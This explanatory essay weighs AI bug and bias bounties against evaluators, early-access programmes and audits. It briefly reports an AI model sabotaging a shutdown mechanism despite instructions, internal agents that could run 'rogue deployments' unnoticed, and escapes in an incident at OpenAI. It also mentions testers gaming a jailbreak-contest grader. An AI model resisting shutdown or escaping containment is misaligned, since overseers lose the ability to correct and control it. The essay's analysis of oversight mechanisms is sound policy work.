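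The essay also calls for a much lower reproducibility threshold than OpenAI's 50%, and suggests that a single case might be enough. Rare behaviour can matter a great deal. In an experiment cited by Turtayev and colleagues, o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 7 of 100 runs despite instructions to allow the shutdown. If that is the true rate, a triager would need 42 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the sabotage at least once.

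A company could use its own logs to confirm a one-off event and pay for the report without reproducing the behaviour. But engineers would still need to know how often the behaviour occurs to tell whether a repair worked. Paying for single cases would also reward persistence, because someone who ran 10,000 automated attempts would have a 63% chance of seeing, at least once, a behaviour that occurs on average once in 10,000 attempts.

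The essay suggests having a language model grade the extra reports against fixed criteria. This would be cheap, but testers in Anthropic's first jailbreak contest gained points by exploiting an automatic grader. A model could sort the reports first, and a person could check each one before the company paid.

### Harms that show only across many users

A tester can show that a chatbot gave a dangerous answer to someone pretending to be in distress, but it is much harder to show that the chatbot is making people more isolated or dependent on it. Brundage and colleagues include emotional dependence, addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm among the risks auditors should examine.

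Suppose a change to a chatbot raises the share of users who become emotionally dependent on it from 0.10% to 0.15%. In a service with 100 million users, that is 50,000 more people. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need to follow about 78,000 users of each version, which a tester with one account, or even a hundred, can't do.

A bounty for such harms would also need a definition of dependence that the company and the researcher both accepted, and nobody could repeat the same users' experience to check the result. The company might be able to fix the problem by reversing the change, but someone has to find the pattern first. The company could give researchers access to anonymised usage data and pay them for their time. They should be paid even if they find no harm, so this would be a research contract rather than a bounty.

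### Bias bounties

Outsiders can test for some bias. Anyone with an account can send a model the same job application under different names and compare the answers. But some of the most serious harm comes from systems that the people affected can't use. Rotterdam's city government used an algorithm to predict welfare fraud, and its biased predictions led to investigations of young single mothers with limited Dutch. Some of them wrongly lost part of their benefits.

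*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended that developers try bounties for both bias and safety. In a 2025 survey, Kucenko and colleagues found five bias bounty programmes.

| Organiser | Who could enter | What entrants did | Prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, 2021 | Anyone with a HackerOne account | Looked for harms in its cropping tool | $7,000 |
| Bias Buccaneers, 2022 | No known restrictions | Built a model to label images of faces | $16,000 |
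| US Department of Defense, 2024 | Members of the public in the US | Looked for biased answers from a language model | $24,000 |
| Bugcrowd, 2024 | Trusted security researchers | Tested clients' models | Depended on the bias found |
| Humane Intelligence, 2024 | The public, but one contest required entrants to be adults and sign a waiver | Worked on datasets in three contests | $9,900 to $10,000 per contest |

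The largest prize pool in these contests was smaller than the $25,000 that OpenAI later offered one person for a biology jailbreak. Several of the contests were also quite unlike a bug bounty. The Bias Buccaneers asked people to build a new model, and one of Humane Intelligence's contests was about choosing where to plant trees. Twitter was the only company to offer a public bias bounty on its own AI tool.

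The Department of Defense contest was closer to a test of a product. It required no coding experience, and the winner, security professional Keith Hoodlet, found that the model discriminated against pregnant women and tended to assume that senior officers were men. Entrants can make such findings reproducible by testing enough variations, but judges still have to decide which differences are unfair. Because the model was open-source, the department might have to rely on someone else for a lasting fix.

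Kucenko and colleagues also describe a more exact method, developed by Globus-Harris and colleagues. Entrants identify a group for which a model performs badly and submit a better model for that group. The organiser tests the new model on data the entrants haven't seen. If it does better than the original, the organiser combines the two. This meets all three requirements of a bounty, because the rule is numerical, the organiser can repeat the test and the entry includes a repair.

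The method needs data with correct answers to measure against, which seldom exist for a chatbot's advice. It also can't correct for people who are missing from the data. And if payment depends on the size of the group, reducing errors for a small group earns less. Cutting the error rate from 20% to 12% for a group that makes up 5% of users lowers the overall rate by 0.4 percentage points, while the same improvement for 0.5% of users lowers it by 0.04. The Algorithmic Justice League had objected to a similar incentive in Twitter's contest.

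The winners in most of these programmes had technical backgrounds, even though four of the five were open to the public. Kucenko and colleagues want organisers to make entry easier for people without coding experience, who may be more familiar with the harm. However, a company worried about poor reports has a reason to make entry harder.

### Evaluators, early access and audits

Companies can also let outsiders examine more than the public product. The table compares bounties with three alternatives. The cost entries are rough judgements because few organisations publish what they spend on this work.

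| | Depth of access | Independence | Breadth of testers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounty | Usually a public product or a test copy | The company sets the rules and judges the reports | Potentially thousands | Low per tester, plus the cost of triage |
| Contracted evaluators | Can include internal models, records and staff | They rely on the company for access | A few specialist groups | High, because experts work for weeks |
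| Early access for researchers | Unreleased models, for a limited time | The company chooses who takes part | Approved applicants | Low for the company if it doesn't pay them |
| Required audits, as proposed | The whole company, including its decisions | Potentially the strongest, depending on who chooses and pays the auditor | A few qualified firms | Probably the highest |

METR's work shows how much researchers can learn from deeper access. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission. The attack on Hugging Face came about two months later.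 No bounty had produced a comparable warning, but METR's warning did not prevent the attack.

METR also assessed GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. That assessment could not have covered the prototype, which OpenAI had not released. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that regular assessments of a whole company are more promising than tests of one model at release, and the July incident supports this.

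METR acknowledged limits on its independence. The companies could not veto its public report, but they could remove confidential details from it, and they could withdraw from the exercise without anyone being told. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly support and didn't consider central. Donors fund its work, but it still needs the companies' goodwill to get access.

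After the July incident, METR wanted investigators to be able to run the models involved, read full transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that three researchers from METR and Redwood worked on OpenAI's premises for six days. They received about 1,300 transcripts and spoke to staff. But OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which excluded its decision in late May to let the evaluation continue.

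Early access brings in more people than an arrangement with one evaluator, but they usually work in less depth. OpenAI described its early access programme as "not a replacement" for its formal testing. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, noted in 2025 that OpenAI had announced no payments for taking part. Unpaid access favours researchers who already have a salary or a grant.

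Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models, computing hardware and decision-making together. Such auditors could have asked who was watching OpenAI's internal tests and what staff did after the first escapes. But a yearly audit might still have missed a problem that developed over a few weeks, which is why Brundage and colleagues also recommend continuous monitoring. They propose four levels of assurance but consider the top two not yet feasible, including the one that could rule out serious deception by the company.

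The paper also warns that an auditor paid by the company may be reluctant to offend it. It recommends disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and research into other ways of paying auditors. The gaps it identifies are still real, but several of its contributors have an interest in the proposal because they work for groups that could carry out these audits.

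Audits also have gaps. Brundage and colleagues found that the California and New York laws they reviewed did not cover emotional dependence and similar harms, and that the EU's code covered them only partly. Their own audit proposal leaves out slower changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

Bounties are better at attracting many people with different ideas. *AI Safety Bounties*, a proposal from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, estimated that conventional bug bounties attract roughly one participant for every $50 of prize money. Difficult work costs more, and Anthropic's first jailbreak contest paid about $519 in rewards per active tester, before staff costs. Rethink Priorities saw safety bounties as "a backup to auditing". This is a sensible division of work because auditors can examine what the public can't see, and bounty hunters can try attacks on the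 public product that a small team might not think of.

### Whether bounties mainly serve publicity

Critics accused Twitter of using its bias bounty to improve its image. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns for responsible use of algorithms, praised the experiment but pointed out that it covered a "relatively unimportant algorithm". The systems that chose which posts and advertisements people saw stayed closed. About 25 participants received nothing. Another critic, Lopez, argued that Twitter got free work from many people and strengthened its position in the debate about bias without giving them meaningful insight into how the tool worked.

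Kucenko and colleagues accept that the contest had shortcomings but still want more companies to run bias bounties. They note that press coverage may focus on the biases people find rather than the company's willingness to look for them. A bounty can therefore bring bad publicity, which may help explain why other companies didn't follow Twitter's example. The market research firm Forrester had predicted that many major companies would offer bias bounties or something similar in 2022. Twitter let entrants publish their findings without further approval, which a company interested only in its image would have had good reason to avoid.

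The criticism of Twitter's choice of target is harder to answer, and it also applies to AI laboratories. A company can invite attacks on a well-guarded public product while doing its riskiest work elsewhere, and the bounty's results may make the whole company look safer than it is.

Low payments can also make a programme look like a token effort. The Effective Altruism Forum essay reports that OpenAI's safety bounty had rewarded only six reports, and that the average payment over the previous three months was $250, the programme's minimum. The most likely explanation, according to the essay, is that OpenAI's products are robust, but it's also possible that too few people know about the programme or that OpenAI is rejecting reports to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepted or rejected, or why.
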